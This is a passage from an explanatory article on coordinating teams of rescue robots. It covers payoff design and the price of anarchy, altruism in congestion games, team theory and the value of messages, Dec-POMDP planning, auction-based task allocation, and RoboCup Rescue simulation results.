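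With a common payoff, the best plan is therefore always an equilibrium, but the robots may reach a worse one. Equal shares can make the best plan unstable, as in the two-site example.

### What designers can guarantee in advance

Designers usually choose payoffs before they know the details of the disaster, so they want a guarantee that holds for a whole class of problems. This guarantee is the lowest price of anarchy of any problem in the class.

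Researchers have found such guarantees for submodular problems, in which robots have diminishing returns, so a robot adds no more to a team than it would add to a smaller part of that team. The guarantees also assume that an extra robot never lowers the total. Both site examples are covering problems, the special case in which a site's value counts in full once one robot goes there and further robots add nothing. If each robot has only a 50% chance of success at a site, a second robot adds something, but less than the first, so the problem is submodular but not a covering problem.

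In all these problems, robots that earn the team total save at least half as many people as the best plan would. The proof for covering problems is short:

1. Take any plan in which the robots are stuck. Let mᵢ be robot i's marginal contribution, the number of people who would die if it did nothing.
2. Some people may be left behind now but saved under the best plan. Let nᵢ be the number of them at the sites that robot i would visit under the best plan.
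3. If robot i alone switched to those sites, the team would gain at least nᵢ people and lose at most mᵢ. The robots are stuck, so nᵢ can't be larger than mᵢ.
4. Nobody counts towards the marginal contribution of more than one robot, so the mᵢ add up to at most the number of people saved now.

The best plan therefore saves at most twice as many people as the stable plan.

A small change to the three-site example reaches this limit. If B holds five people and C holds none, the plan with the drone at A and the crawler at C saves five. No single move raises that number, but the best plan saves ten.

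Equal shares have the same limit for large teams. Suppose ten robots can all reach a site with ten people, and nine other sites hold one person each. If every robot goes to the large site, each earns 1 and would earn 1 at any other site, so none gains by moving. This plan saves 10 people out of a possible 19. With n robots, the ratio is n/(2n − 1), which approaches 1/2 as the team grows.

### Payoffs designed for the worst case

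A designer can do better by paying robots something other than the team total or an equal share. The first part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* describes a rule for covering problems that guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best result (e is the constant 2.718…). When k robots are at a site, each earns the site's value multiplied by

f(k) = [(k − 1)!/(e − 1)] × [e − (1/0! + 1/1! + … + 1/(k − 1)!)].

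A robot alone at a site gets its full value. Two robots there get about 42% each, and three get about 25% each.

| Payoff | What each of two robots at a site earns | Guarantee in covering problems |
|---|---|---|
| **Marginal contribution** | 0% | 50% |
| **Optimised rule** | 42% | 63% |
| **Equal share** | 50% | 50% |

The team total has the same guarantee as marginal contribution, because a robot ranks its actions the same way under both. A robot that earns nothing for joining a teammate never crowds a site, but it also never prompts the teammate to move to a better one. Under equal shares, robots do prompt each other to move, but they crowd together too easily. The optimised rule falls between the two.

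The optimised rule works in the three-site example because the crawler would earn about 2.1 by joining the drone at A, compared with 1 at C. It therefore moves, and the drone then leaves for B. In the two-site example, the rule fails because a robot that shares site A still earns about 2.5, more than the 2 it would get at B. Both robots stay at A and save six people instead of eight. The best plan is no longer stable, though it would be under the team total. *Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems* studies this conflict as a trade-off between anarchy and stability. The optimal rule also depends on team size. If the designers know there will be only two robots, equal shares are optimal and guarantee two thirds of the best result.

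Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden's *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) measured the benefit of optimised payoffs for other submodular problems. They randomly generated 100,000 descriptions of how much each additional agent adds at a site, with up to ten agents and diminishing returns. For each description, they calculated the exact worst case under the team total and under the best payoffs that depend only on conditions at the agent's own sites. The optimised payoffs improved the guarantee by a factor of about 1.144 on average, which would raise a guarantee of 55% to about 63%. This figure averages worst cases, so it doesn't mean that a typical team would rescue 14% more people.

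How much a designer can guarantee depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Let W(k) be the expected value that k robots achieve at a site, and n the size of the team. The curvature is

c = 1 − [W(n) − W(n − 1)]/W(1).

The curvature c is 0 if the last robot adds as much as the first, and 1 if it adds nothing. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2021), in *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions*, give a method for calculating payoffs that guarantee a stable plan at least 1 − c/e of the best plan's value. If each robot succeeds half the time, one robot gives a 0.5 chance of success and two give 0.75. The second robot adds half as much as the first, so c is 0.5 and the guarantee is about 82%. For ten such robots, c is almost 1 and the guarantee is close to 63%.

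These results assume that robots know who else is at a site. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (2025) extends the calculation to agents with limited information. In its numerical results, marginal contribution was optimal for covering problems with "blind" agents, which can't observe the others' choices.

Guarantees are much weaker when robots achieve more together than separately. Suppose one robot at site D can save one person, but two can lift the rubble and save four. At site E, one robot can save three people and two can save twelve. If both robots are at D and one moves to E, the total stays at four, with three people saved at E and one at D. Robots that move only when it raises the team's total can therefore stay at D, although they could save twelve people at E. If each robot is instead credited with an equal share of the people saved at its site, each gets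 two at D and would get three by going to E alone, so one moves and the other follows.

The second part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* proves that equal shares give the best possible guarantee in problems of this kind, but that guarantee can be low. If the value achieved at a site grows with the square of the number of robots there, equal shares guarantee a team of ten only 10% of the best result. By the same formula, the team total guarantees about 5%.

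### When altruism makes the worst case worse

The crawler in the three-site example gets stuck because it cares about the drone's rescues as well as its own. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, examined how this problem changes as agents become more altruistic. Many of their agents have costs rather than payoffs, and each tries to minimise

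(1 − α)Cᵢ + αC,

where Cᵢ is the agent's own cost and C is the total. When C is the sum of everyone's costs, α is the altruism weight that the agent gives everyone else. The price of anarchy in the table is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost, so 1 is ideal and higher is worse. For utility games, which have payoffs, it is the best total divided by the worst equilibrium's total.

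| Type of game | Price of anarchy | At α = 0 | At α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear congestion** | (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) | 2.5 | 3 |
| **Cost sharing, n agents** | n/(1 − α) | n | no limit |
| **Valid utility** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Symmetric congestion, one road each** | 4/(3 + α) | 1.33 | 1 |

In a linear congestion game, agents choose routes, and the delay on each road rises linearly with the number of agents using it. In a cost-sharing game, the users of a facility split its cost equally. Chen and colleagues credit both congestion formulas to earlier work by Caragiannis and colleagues, and extend the first to agents with different altruism weights.

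An evacuation shows why altruism can increase delays. Three buses are leaving a flooded town, and each can take a direct route or a detour. Crossing a bridge takes 2 minutes multiplied by the number of buses that use it. Driving down a lane takes 1 minute multiplied by the number of buses that use it. (These numbers come from an example by Chen and colleagues, with bridges and lanes in place of abstract resources.)

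| | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| **Bus 1** | bridge 1, lane 1 | bridges 2 and 3, lane 2 |
| **Bus 2** | bridge 2, lane 2 | bridges 1 and 3, lane 3 |
| **Bus 3** | bridge 3, lane 3 | bridges 1 and 2, lane 1 |

If every bus takes its direct route, each needs 2 + 1 = 3 minutes, for a total of 9. If every bus takes its detour, each bridge carries two buses, so each bus needs 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 minutes, for a total of 27.

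Suppose all three buses are on their detours and the driver of bus 1 considers switching. Bridge 1 would then carry three buses and lane 1 two, so bus 1 would need 6 + 2 = 8 minutes instead of 9. Bus 2 would still need 9, because it would lose as much time on bridge 1 as it saved on bridge 3. Bus 3 would need 10, so the total would remain 27.

A self-interested driver switches to save a minute. The drivers of bus 3 and then bus 2 also gain by switching, and the total falls to 9. Drivers who care only about the total have no reason to make the first switch, because it leaves the total at 27. If each direct route took even 0.1 minutes longer, switching alone would raise the total to 27.1, so they would have a reason not to switch.

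Stable plans can fall much further below the best plan when teams share costs. Suppose four rescue teams share a boat that costs 8, although a boat that costs 1 would be enough for all of them. A self-interested team would switch to the cheaper boat because it would pay 1 instead of 2. But the other three would still need the expensive boat, so the total cost would rise from 8 to 9. A team that counts only the total would therefore stay, however much the expensive boat cost, so the price of anarchy has no limit when α is 1.

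Altruism makes good plans more stable, but it can also make bad plans stable. In linear congestion games, the cost of the best equilibrium is at most 2/(1 + α) times the lowest possible cost, so with fully altruistic agents (α = 1) the best plan is always an equilibrium.

In symmetric congestion games, everyone chooses a single road from the same list. If one road is too crowded, moving one driver to a better road lowers the total delay, so the drivers don't need to move together. Chen and colleagues prove that every equilibrium is then optimal if all the drivers are fully altruistic. If drivers choose roads at random, however, the expected total delay in an equilibrium can be almost twice the minimum, whatever their altruism weights.

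Valid utility games are closer to the rescue examples. They have diminishing returns, each agent earns at least its marginal contribution, and the payoffs add up to no more than the total welfare. Covering problems with equal shares meet these conditions. No altruism weight improves the guarantee of one half for the whole class, but some weights improve it for these covering problems.

To see this, let g be the altruism weight that every robot gives its teammates. Each robot then acts as if it earned a site's full value when alone there and (1 − g)/k of it when k robots are there. With these payoffs, the formula for covering problems in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* gives a guarantee, for teams of any size, of

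1/(1 + m), where m is the larger of (1 + g)/2 and 1 − g.

A stable plan is guaranteed to achieve at least 50% of the best plan's value when the robots are self-interested (g = 0). The guarantee rises to 60% at g = 1/3 and falls back to 50% when they are team-minded (g = 1). A moderate value of the weight g therefore achieves most of what the optimised rule does. The robots are sure to split up in the two-site example if g is above 1/3, and they avoid the poor equilibrium in the three-site example if g is below 3/5, so a weight of 1/2 leads to the best plan in both.

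### How often robots get stuck

These guarantees describe worst cases that may be rare, so a payoff with a poor worst case could still be the best choice on average. Simulations by Chandan and colleagues in 2021 support this. Each simulation had ten vehicles and eleven targets with random values. Each vehicle could reach two random targets and had a 50%, 60% or 70% chance of success, depending on the test. The vehicles took turns choosing their best response until none could gain by switching targets. Across 1,000 random problems for each success rate, the team total had a lower minimum than equal shares or the payoffs designed for the worst case, but it also had the highest median. Under all three payoffs, the vehicles found the best plan in at least a quarter of the problems.

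The second part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* reports a similar test with an 80% success rate and 100,000 random problems. Under marginal contribution, the lowest result was 71.5% of the best plan, above the guarantee of 55.6%. The optimised payoffs had a lowest result of 80.2% and a guarantee of 68.8%. They also produced fewer poor results overall, which seems to conflict with the high median for the team total.

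The test with 100,000 problems recorded the worst equilibrium of each problem, whether or not vehicles would have reached it, while the other test recorded the equilibrium that the vehicles did reach. Under a common payoff, a problem can have both good and bad equilibria, and vehicles that take turns often end up in a good one.

Suppose the three sites in the example have random sizes drawn from the same distribution. Site A, which both robots can reach, is then the largest a third of the time. When it is, team-minded robots have two equilibria, one with the drone at A and the other with the crawler there, and one of them usually saves fewer people. If the robots start from a random plan and take turns in a random order, they reach the worse equilibrium half the time, so they get stuck there in about one disaster in six.

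A designer who expects many varied missions and cares about the average has good reason to use the team total. The worst case matters more when the same difficulty is likely to recur. For example, if drones can always reach roofs and crawlers can always reach basements, the team may face the same difficulty in every building.

### Ways out of a poor equilibrium

Designers can also keep the team total and change how the robots search for a plan, most directly by letting two robots change their choices together. In the three-site example, the drone and crawler would compare 6 with 9 and change sites together. On the flooded roads, if buses 1 and 3 switched together, the total delay would fall from 27 to 21, and bus 2 would then have a reason to switch too.

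*Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2023) studies teams in which any group of up to k agents can change their actions together if this raises the team total. The best plan is stable for every k because no group can improve on it. As k increases, fewer of the poor plans remain stable. In covering problems with 20 agents, a stable plan is guaranteed to achieve at least half of the best plan's total when agents move alone, and all of it when all 20 can move together.

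The number of joint moves to check grows quickly with group size. If each of 20 robots has five options, there are about 100 moves for single robots, 4,750 for pairs, 142,500 for groups of three and 95 trillion for all 20 together. Checking pairs is therefore a reasonable compromise, but if a job needs three robots, a plan that no pair can improve may still fall short of the best one.

Robots can also escape a stable but inferior plan by occasionally making a worse choice. Under one common rule, a robot makes a switch that lowers the total by d rescues with probability 1/(1 + eᵈ). With the drone at A and the crawler at C, the drone would lose one rescue by moving to B, so it moves 27% of the time when it reconsiders. The crawler then almost always moves to A, which completes the best plan. Leaving the best plan would lower the total by four rescues, so a robot that reconsiders leaves only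 1.8% of the time. If a random robot reconsiders at each step, the team is at the best plan about 92% of the time in the long run.

Robots should explore this way while they negotiate a plan, before they start driving, so that nobody dies because of a random choice. Exploration works badly when leaving a stable plan requires a large loss first. If a robot had to give up ten rescues before its teammate could respond, it would make that move only about once in 22,000 attempts.

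The designers could also have a central planner choose all the actions at once. This is easy for small teams, since ten robots with two options each have only 1,024 possible plans, and a computer can check them all. Even for large teams, a computer can quickly find the best plan if each robot visits one site and each site needs only one robot. The problem becomes hard when each option covers several sites, as a search route does. If P is not equal to NP, as most computer scientists believe, no efficient method can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the best result for covering problems in general. The optimised payoffs give the same guarantee without a planner.

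A simple planner can also make the same mistake as the robots. If it always makes the assignment that adds the most rescues, it may first send the drone to A, and the crawler can then add only the one person at C. A planner also has to receive reports from every robot and send orders back, which may be impossible after a disaster.

A planner can still be useful if it only provides a starting plan. Team-minded robots that can calculate the total correctly and move one at a time will change the plan only to save more people, so they never do worse than the starting plan. Robots with equal shares might abandon a good starting plan, as they would in the two-site example.

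## Partial information and the division of work

In most of the examples so far, the robots know how many people are at each site and what every plan would achieve. After a real disaster, a robot knows mostly what its own sensors have detected, and it can have the same goal as its teammates without knowing what they have seen.

### Two cutters on one power line

Suppose two robots are in different wings of a collapsed school, each with a cutter that can free everyone in its wing. Each wing independently holds either four people or one, with equal probability, and each robot sees only its own wing. The cutters share a power line that can run only one of them. Nobody gets out if both robots switch on, because the fuse blows, or if neither does.

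A plan for this team has to be a pair of rules, each of which tells a robot what to do for every number it might see. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory of such problems in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). In team theory, the members share one payoff, but they have different information and make different decisions. Let s be the true situation, P(s) its probability, yᵢ(s) what robot i observes in it, and dᵢ the rule that robot i follows. The best rules maximise the expected team payoff,

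Σ P(s) U(d₁(y₁(s)), d₂(y₂(s)), s), summed over all situations s.

The table shows the number of people rescued under three pairs of rules. The four situations are equally likely.

| | Four in both wings | Four in wing 1 only | Four in wing 2 only | One in each | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each robot cuts if it sees four** | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Robot 1 always cuts, robot 2 never does** | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
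| **Robot 1 cuts if it sees four, and otherwise tells robot 2 to cut** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.25 |

Without a radio, the pair saves the most people on average if both robots ignore what they see and the same one cuts every time. The rule "cut if you see four" saves fewer people, though it sounds more sensible. The robots can get stuck with this rule because it is also an equilibrium. A robot that sees four people expects to save two by cutting, because its partner stays off half the time. If it stays off instead, its partner saves four people half the time, which also averages two. A robot that sees one person does better to stay off.

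Radner proved in 1962 that team members can't get stuck in this way if the payoff is a smooth, concave function of their actions and some technical conditions hold. His result doesn't cover a cutter that is either on or off.

### What a message is worth

The value of a message is the best average payoff the team can get with it, minus the best it can get without it. In the school, a single signal from robot 1 has a value of 3.25 − 2.5 = 0.75 rescues. A reply from robot 2 would add nothing, because wing 2 can't hold more people than wing 1 when wing 1 holds four, or fewer when wing 1 holds one.

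If the wings hold either H or L people, with H the larger number, the same calculation gives the signal a value of (H − L)/4. For four and three people, that is only 0.25 expected rescues. If each cutter had its own power line, both robots would cut regardless of what the other had seen, and the signal would have no value. The robots therefore lose little by not communicating when their tasks don't interfere, or when a fixed plan does almost as well as an informed one. Sending a message can also reduce expected rescues. If robot 1 had to leave its post to get a signal, and lost 0.5 expected rescues by doing so, it should go when the possible numbers are four and one but not when they are four and three.

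Robot 1 needs to signal in only one of its two cases, because robot 2 can infer the other from silence. Suppose one signal in ten gets lost. If robot 1 signals "stay off" when it sees four people, a lost signal makes both robots cut and blows the fuse, and the average is 3.05 rescues. If it signals "go ahead" when it sees one person, a lost signal means that neither robot cuts, and the average is 3.125. The second scheme is better because signals can get lost only in the case where fewer people can be rescued. It beats the fixed plan as long as fewer than 60% of signals get lost.

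### The fire-fighting benchmark

The robots in the school choose only once, but in most rescue work robots act, observe and act again as the situation changes. The standard model for this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In a Markov decision process, the next state of the world depends only on the current state and the agents' actions. "Partially observable" means that the agents don't see the whole state, and "decentralised" means that each agent must act on its own observations.

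Researchers often test planning methods on a small fire-fighting problem that Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis described in 2008. In one common version, two agents protect a row of three houses.

| Part of a Dec-POMDP | In the fire-fighting problem |
|---|---|
| **Agents** | Two firefighters |
| **States** | A fire level of 0, 1 or 2 for each house, which makes 27 combinations |
| **Actions** | Each agent chooses one of the three houses to go to |
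| **Transition probabilities** | How likely each fire is to grow, shrink or spread |
| **Reward** | Minus the sum of the fire levels at each step, the same for both agents |
| **Observations** | Each agent sees flames or no flames at its own house |
| **Observation probabilities** | An agent sees flames 20% of the time at level 0, 50% at level 1 and 80% at level 2 |
| **Starting probabilities** | Every fire level is equally likely at each house |
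| **Horizon** | The number of steps |

Two agents at the same house put its fire out completely. One agent alone always lowers the fire by one level if no neighbouring house is burning, and has a 60% chance of doing so otherwise. A burning house with no agent has a 40% chance of getting worse, or 80% if a neighbouring house is burning. A house that is not on fire can catch fire only if a neighbouring house is burning, also with an 80% chance.

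The agents' observations are unreliable as well as local. If the three fire levels are equally likely and an agent sees no flames, the chance that the house is burning anyway is (0.5 + 0.2)/(0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2), or about 47%. Suppose agent 1 then sees flames at the first house while agent 2 sees none at the third. They might do best to put out the fire at the first house together, but agent 2 doesn't know that agent 1 saw flames there. Agent 1 can't tell whether agent 2 will come, because it doesn't know what agent 2 has seen.

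### Why a team is harder to plan for than one robot

A single firefighter with the same poor eyesight would have a simpler problem. It could keep a belief, a probability for each of the 27 states, and update it after every observation. The belief contains everything in the firefighter's past that matters for its next choice. A planner can therefore start at the last step, find the best action for each possible history, and work backwards. With three actions, two observations and four steps, there are 259 histories.

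This method fails with two agents. Agent 1's best action depends on where agent 2 will go, which depends on what agent 2 has seen and on the rule it follows. But the planner must also choose agent 2's rule, and the best choice depends on agent 1's rule. The planner therefore can't choose the best action for each history separately, and the simplest approach is to compare complete pairs of rules. A rule for four steps assigns one of three houses to each of 15 possible sequences of observations, so each agent has 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, possible rules, and there are about 206 trillion pairs. A fifth step raises the number of pairs to about 4 × 10²⁹.

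Better methods rule out most pairs without checking them, but the problem remains hard in general. Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein proved in 2002 that finding the best joint plan is NEXP-complete, even for two agents. The class NEXP contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Computer scientists have proved that no efficient algorithm can solve the hardest of them in every case, but the similar claim about NP is still unproven. The single-robot problem is PSPACE-complete, so a modest amount of memory is enough to solve it, although it may take a very long time.

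If the robots could share every observation instantly and without using any resources, they would always have the same belief, and a planner could treat them as one robot with several bodies. The extra difficulty therefore comes from their separate observations. The proof concerns the worst case. Planners can solve small problems exactly, but teams of dozens of robots need simpler methods.

### Auctions without money

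A simpler method is to have the robots bid their costs for each task and give the task to the lowest bidder. Koenig, Tovey and colleagues (2006), in *The Power of Sequential Single-Item Auctions for Agent Coordination*, explain why this suits teams with scattered information. A robot's cost depends on its position and the obstacles it has found, but the robot only needs to send the cost. The robots can also calculate their bids at the same time, which spreads the work.

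Economists who design auctions for people have to deal with bidders who lie or collude. *Tutorial on Auction-Based Agent Coordination at AAAI 2006* (Dias, Jones and colleagues, 2006) points out that robots on a team bid as their designers ask them to. The designers set each robot's objective, so they can program it to bid its true cost, for the same reason that teammates with a common payoff can report honestly.

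In a first-price auction, the winner does the task for the amount it bid, and in a second-price auction, for the next-lowest bid. Economists care about the difference because the second-price rule removes the incentive to lie. If every robot bids truthfully anyway, both auctions give the task to the same robot, so the price doesn't matter and no money needs to change hands. Payments become useful when the robots have different owners.

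Koenig and colleagues study the sequential single-item auction, which awards one task per round. In each round, every robot bids on the remaining tasks, and the lowest bid overall wins. The robots then calculate new bids, because a robot that has just won a task may now pass close to another one.

### The bid determines what the team minimises

Suppose two robots stand at 0 and 20 metres along a corridor, with people at 4, 8 and 12 metres. Under one bidding rule, each robot bids the distance a person would add to its route. Under another, it bids the total length of its route with that person included. The table shows each robot's lowest bid in each round, with the person's position in brackets.

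| | Robot at 0 | Robot at 20 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Added distance, round 1** | 4 (at 4) | 8 (at 12) | Robot at 0 |
| **Added distance, round 2** | 4 (at 8) | 8 (at 12) | Robot at 0 |
| **Added distance, round 3** | 4 (at 12) | 8 (at 12) | Robot at 0 |
| **Own total distance, round 1** | 4 (at 4) | 8 (at 12) | Robot at 0 |
| **Own total distance, round 2** | 8 (at 8) | 8 (at 12) | Tie, broken in favour of the robot at 0 |
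| **Own total distance, round 3** | 12 (at 12) | 8 (at 12) | Robot at 20 |

If the robots bid the added distance, the robot at 0 goes to all three people and the other stays put. The total distance and the longest trip are both 12 metres. If they bid their own total distance, the robot at 0 goes to the people at 4 and 8 metres, and the robot at 20 goes to the person at 12. The total rises to 16 metres, but the longest trip falls to 8. Breaking the tie the other way would give the same result, because the robot at 0 would then win the person at 8 metres in the last round.

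Both bids are truthful and differ only in what each robot is asked to report. The added distance is the robot's marginal effect on the team's total distance, so this auction repeatedly makes the award that raises the total least. *The Generation of Bidding Rules for Auction-Based Robot Coordination* (Tovey, Lagoudakis and colleagues, 2005) generalizes this idea. The designers choose a team objective, and each robot bids how much winning a task would worsen the team's result under that objective, or a number that leads to a similar division of work.

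Dias and colleagues give three objectives with typical uses. Minimising the total distance saves energy, which is useful on another planet, for example. Minimising the longest trip finishes the whole job soonest, which suits mine clearing. For search and rescue, they suggest minimising the average time until a robot arrives. Each robot then bids the amount that a task would add to the sum of the arrival times on its route. In the corridor, the robots also split the work under this bidding rule. At one metre per minute, the average wait is 6.7 minutes, compared with 8 minutes if one robot does everything.

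In their simulations with two robots and ten scattered targets, the choice of bid made a large difference.

| | Total distance | Longest trip | Average arrival time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bid added distance** | 194 | 169 | 79 |
| **Bid own total distance** | 219 | 126 | 61 |
| **Bid added arrival time** | 219 | 128 | 59 |
| **Best possible for each measure** | 189 | 109 | 55 |

The first rule wastes the least fuel, but people wait about a third longer under it than under the third rule.

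None of the three objectives measures how many people survive. If everyone in the corridor can survive for ten minutes, the plan with one robot saves two people and the split saves three. A designer who can estimate survival times could instead have the robots bid expected rescues and award each task to the robot that adds the most expected rescues. Whether one person's very long wait should count for more than the average is a question of fairness among the people waiting.

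### How far an auction can miss the best plan

In *Auction-Based Multi-Robot Routing* (2005), Lagoudakis, Markakis and colleagues proved the first guarantees for this range of objectives and bidding rules. The guarantees compare the cost of the auction's plan with the lowest possible cost.

| Objective | With a suitable bidding rule, the cost is at most |
|---|---|
| **Total distance** | 2 times the minimum |
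| **Longest trip** | 2n times the minimum, for n robots |
| **Average arrival time** | A multiple of the minimum that grows in proportion to the number of targets |

The proofs assume that the robots are identical and know the terrain. They also assume that the distance between two places is the same in both directions and that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

Koenig and colleagues sketch the proof for total distance. In terms of a rescue, it goes as follows:

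1. Call a place covered if a robot starts there or has already won a person there. In each round, let d be the shortest distance from a covered place to a person whom no robot has won.
2. The robot responsible for that covered place could go to the person and back, which would add at most 2d to its route. The winning bid is therefore at most 2d.
3. The distances d from all the rounds add up to no more than the length of the shortest network that links every person to some robot.
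4. The routes in the best plan also form such a network, so they can't be shorter than the shortest one.

The team's total distance is therefore at most twice the minimum. It can exceed the minimum by half. Suppose the robots are at 0 and 2 metres along a line and the people are at 1 and 3. The robots should travel one metre each, but three bids tie for lowest in the first round, at 1 metre. If the tie-break sends the robot at 2 to the person at 1, that robot then bids 2 for the person at 3, while the other robot bids 3. The first robot wins both people and travels three metres, when the minimum total is two.

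The guarantees are weakest for the objectives that matter most in a rescue. With ten robots, the longest trip could in theory be up to 20 times as long as necessary. But in most of the experiments that Dias and colleagues describe, the auction's solution was within a factor of 1.4 of the optimum.

Other auctions balance speed and quality differently. In a parallel auction, the robots bid on all the tasks at once and never revise their bids. Suppose five robots stand one metre apart, facing five people who are also one metre apart and 100 metres away. Each robot wins the person opposite, and together they travel 500 metres, although one robot could reach everyone in 104. The gap has no upper limit as the team grows. In a combinatorial auction, robots bid on sets of tasks. If they bid on every set, the auction finds the best plan, but ten people form 1,023 sets. In one test, the robots travelled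 427 units after a parallel auction and 280 after a sequential one, compared with a minimum of 271.

### From the allocation to the rescue

A division of tasks that looks good in planning may work badly once the robots start moving. Schneider, Balas and colleagues, in *Evaluating auction-based task allocation in multi-robot teams*, simulated three robots that had to visit eight points in rooms along a hallway. They compared the sequential and parallel auctions with two simpler methods, and measured how far the robots actually drove and how long the job took.

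When the robots started far apart, the sequential auction did best. The team drove 17.7 metres and finished in 229 seconds, compared with 25.6 metres and 381 seconds after a parallel auction. When all three started close together, the parallel auction gave every point to the same robot. The other two stood idle, and the job took 1,056 seconds instead of 435. Bidding in the sequential auction took about one second, so the extra rounds added almost no time at this scale.

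On larger maps, calculating the bids can take much longer, because a robot first has to find a route to each target. Kishimoto and Sturtevant (2008), in *Optimized Algorithms for Multi-Agent Routing*, had robots estimate distances on a simplified map. On maps of 800 by 800 squares, this made bidding about a hundred times faster, and the resulting routes were only a few per cent longer. Estimates don't have to be exact as long as the same robot wins. In the last round of the added-distance auction in the corridor, for example, the robot at 0 wins with a bid of 4 against 8, so rubble could add almost four metres to its route without changing the winner. *Auction algorithm sensitivity for multi-robot task allocation* (2023) describes how to calculate such a margin for every cost.

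Auctions also need messages, which may get lost. Dias and colleagues report a test with 23 tasks in which the robots completed 21 on average when communication worked normally. When every message was lost, the robots went to the tasks anyway, so they still completed 21 but travelled 159 metres instead of 121, about 31% more. The result would be much worse if a duplicated visit used up time needed to save a trapped person.

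If a robot fails, its teammates can auction its tasks again once they notice the failure. The lecture slides *Multi-robot Coordination and Task Allocation* (Ramamoorthy, 2012) suggest that robots watch for broken radio links, try to confirm that a teammate has failed, and then ask the others which tasks it had. Some tasks also require robots to bid on joint plans. In one example, three robots have to reach their targets without losing radio contact with a tower. The blue robot proposes routes for itself and the red robot. The red robot bids very high because its new route would cut its link to the yellow robot. The red robot then proposes that the blue robot take a longer route so that everyone stays in contact, and the blue robot accepts.

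A team can also assign tasks without an auctioneer. In the Consensus-Based Bundle Algorithm (CBBA), each robot lists the tasks it is bidding for and sends nearby robots the best bids it has on record. When it receives a better bid for a task on its list, it drops that task and any it added later, then looks for others. The robots' lists eventually stop conflicting, even though no robot communicates with the whole team.

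*Auction-Consensus Algorithm with Learned Bidding Scheme for Multi-Robot Systems* (Rodriguez, Tarawneh and colleagues, 2026) argues that CBBA often divides tasks poorly because engineers write its scoring formulas by hand and the robots choose greedily. It proposes learned bids, which could take account of tasks a robot may want later. But the usual proof that CBBA reaches agreement assumes that a task never becomes more attractive as a robot's list grows. A learned bid can break this assumption, for example by rating a second victim in the same building more highly than the first. Designers who want to keep the proof have to ensure that the learned bids satisfy this assumption.

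### A simulated city after an earthquake

RoboCup Rescue is an international competition in which programs control rescue teams in a simulated city. *Exploiting spatial locality and heterogeneity of agents for search and rescue teamwork* (Parker, Nunes and colleagues, 2015) used six maps from the 2013 final round, based on Berlin, Eindhoven, Istanbul, Kobe, Mexico City and Paris. Each map had between 736 and 1,618 buildings and between 155 and 300 civilians.

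Ambulances dig out civilians and take them to a refuge, fire trucks put out fires, and police clear debris from the roads. Each type had between 26 and 50 agents. The agents have a street map, but they don't know which roads are blocked or where the fires and civilians are, and they can detect only what is close to them. Radio messages can get lost or arrive empty without the sender knowing. The Berlin map allowed 64 bytes of radio traffic per step, enough for about six messages of average size. The Istanbul map had no radio, so agents could only shout to others nearby.

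Parker and colleagues compared seven ways of controlling the agents. Four of them didn't use teams:

- **Sample agents** come with the simulator. They do whatever tasks they find and never communicate.
- **Independent agents** share what they find, but each chooses its own tasks.
- **Auction agents** use a sequential single-item auction to plan several tasks ahead.
- **Max-sum agents** exchange messages to look for a joint assignment with a high total value.

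An independent agent uses a simple formula to value each task and picks the one with the highest value. For an ambulance, the value is 100 minus how deeply the civilian is buried, divided by the distance. The agents share the goal of saving civilians and buildings, but none calculates the city's total score before acting.

The other three methods group nearby agents into teams, initially of up to about seven. A team member divides a task's value by 1 + e^(D/400), where D is the task's distance in metres from the centre of the team. Suppose an ambulance is 400 metres from the centre. One civilian is 150 metres farther out, and another, buried equally deeply, is 200 metres back towards the centre. An independent ambulance would go to the first civilian, who is closer, but a team member goes to the second, where police and fire trucks are more likely to be nearby. The agents thus coordinate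 without sending any messages about who does what.

Stable teams never change members. In fluid teams, each agent keeps a score that rises while it works and falls while it travels or searches. A control centre moves an agent to another team if agents of its type are busier there and the trip is short enough. For example, suppose ambulances have an average score of 40 in one team and 80 in another, and the centre looks ten steps ahead. A trip of four steps gives a gain of 80 × (10 − 4) − 40 × 10 = 80, so one ambulance moves. A trip of five steps gives no gain, so the ambulance stays. Split teams work in the same way but never combine ambulances and fire trucks, because burning buildings and trapped civilians are often in different places. Police can join either kind of team.

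The table averages the results over the six cities, with five runs in each. The competition score is a percentage of the maximum.

| | Civilians alive | Buildings not burnt | Competition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sample agents** | 47% | 22% | 21% |
| **Auction** | 47% | 35% | 27% |
| **Max-sum** | 51% | 35% | 30% |
| **Independent agents** | 55% | 45% | 37% |
| **Stable teams** | 57% | 45% | 36% |
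| **Fluid teams** | 57% | 58% | 44% |
| **Split teams** | 58% | 66% | 47% |

Split teams scored about a quarter higher than independent agents, but most of the gain came from saving buildings. Only about three more civilians in every hundred survived. The competition score multiplies a term for the civilians by the square root of the buildings' remaining health, so raising that health from 45% to 66% increases the score by about a fifth even if no more civilians survive. For a designer who cares only about lives, forming teams was a small improvement in these tests.

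Forming teams helped only when agents could change teams. Stable teams scored slightly lower overall than independent agents, and in Eindhoven they scored only 16%, compared with 42% for independent agents. Many fire trucks stayed with ambulances that were working far from any fire, while other districts burned.

The guarantees for auctions assume that the robots know all the targets and can exchange bids, so the auction's poor result doesn't contradict them. In the simulated cities, the agents knew of only a few tasks at first, so the auction sent them to those places and they were far away when other tasks appeared. On the maps with little radio capacity, bids also arrived late or not at all. Parker and colleagues conclude that quick, greedy choices work better than long-term plans when agents can see so little. Their comparison doesn't separate the effect of planning ahead from the effect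 of needing more messages. The auction might have done much better with a better radio, although it also lost to independent agents in Mexico City, where radio capacity was high.
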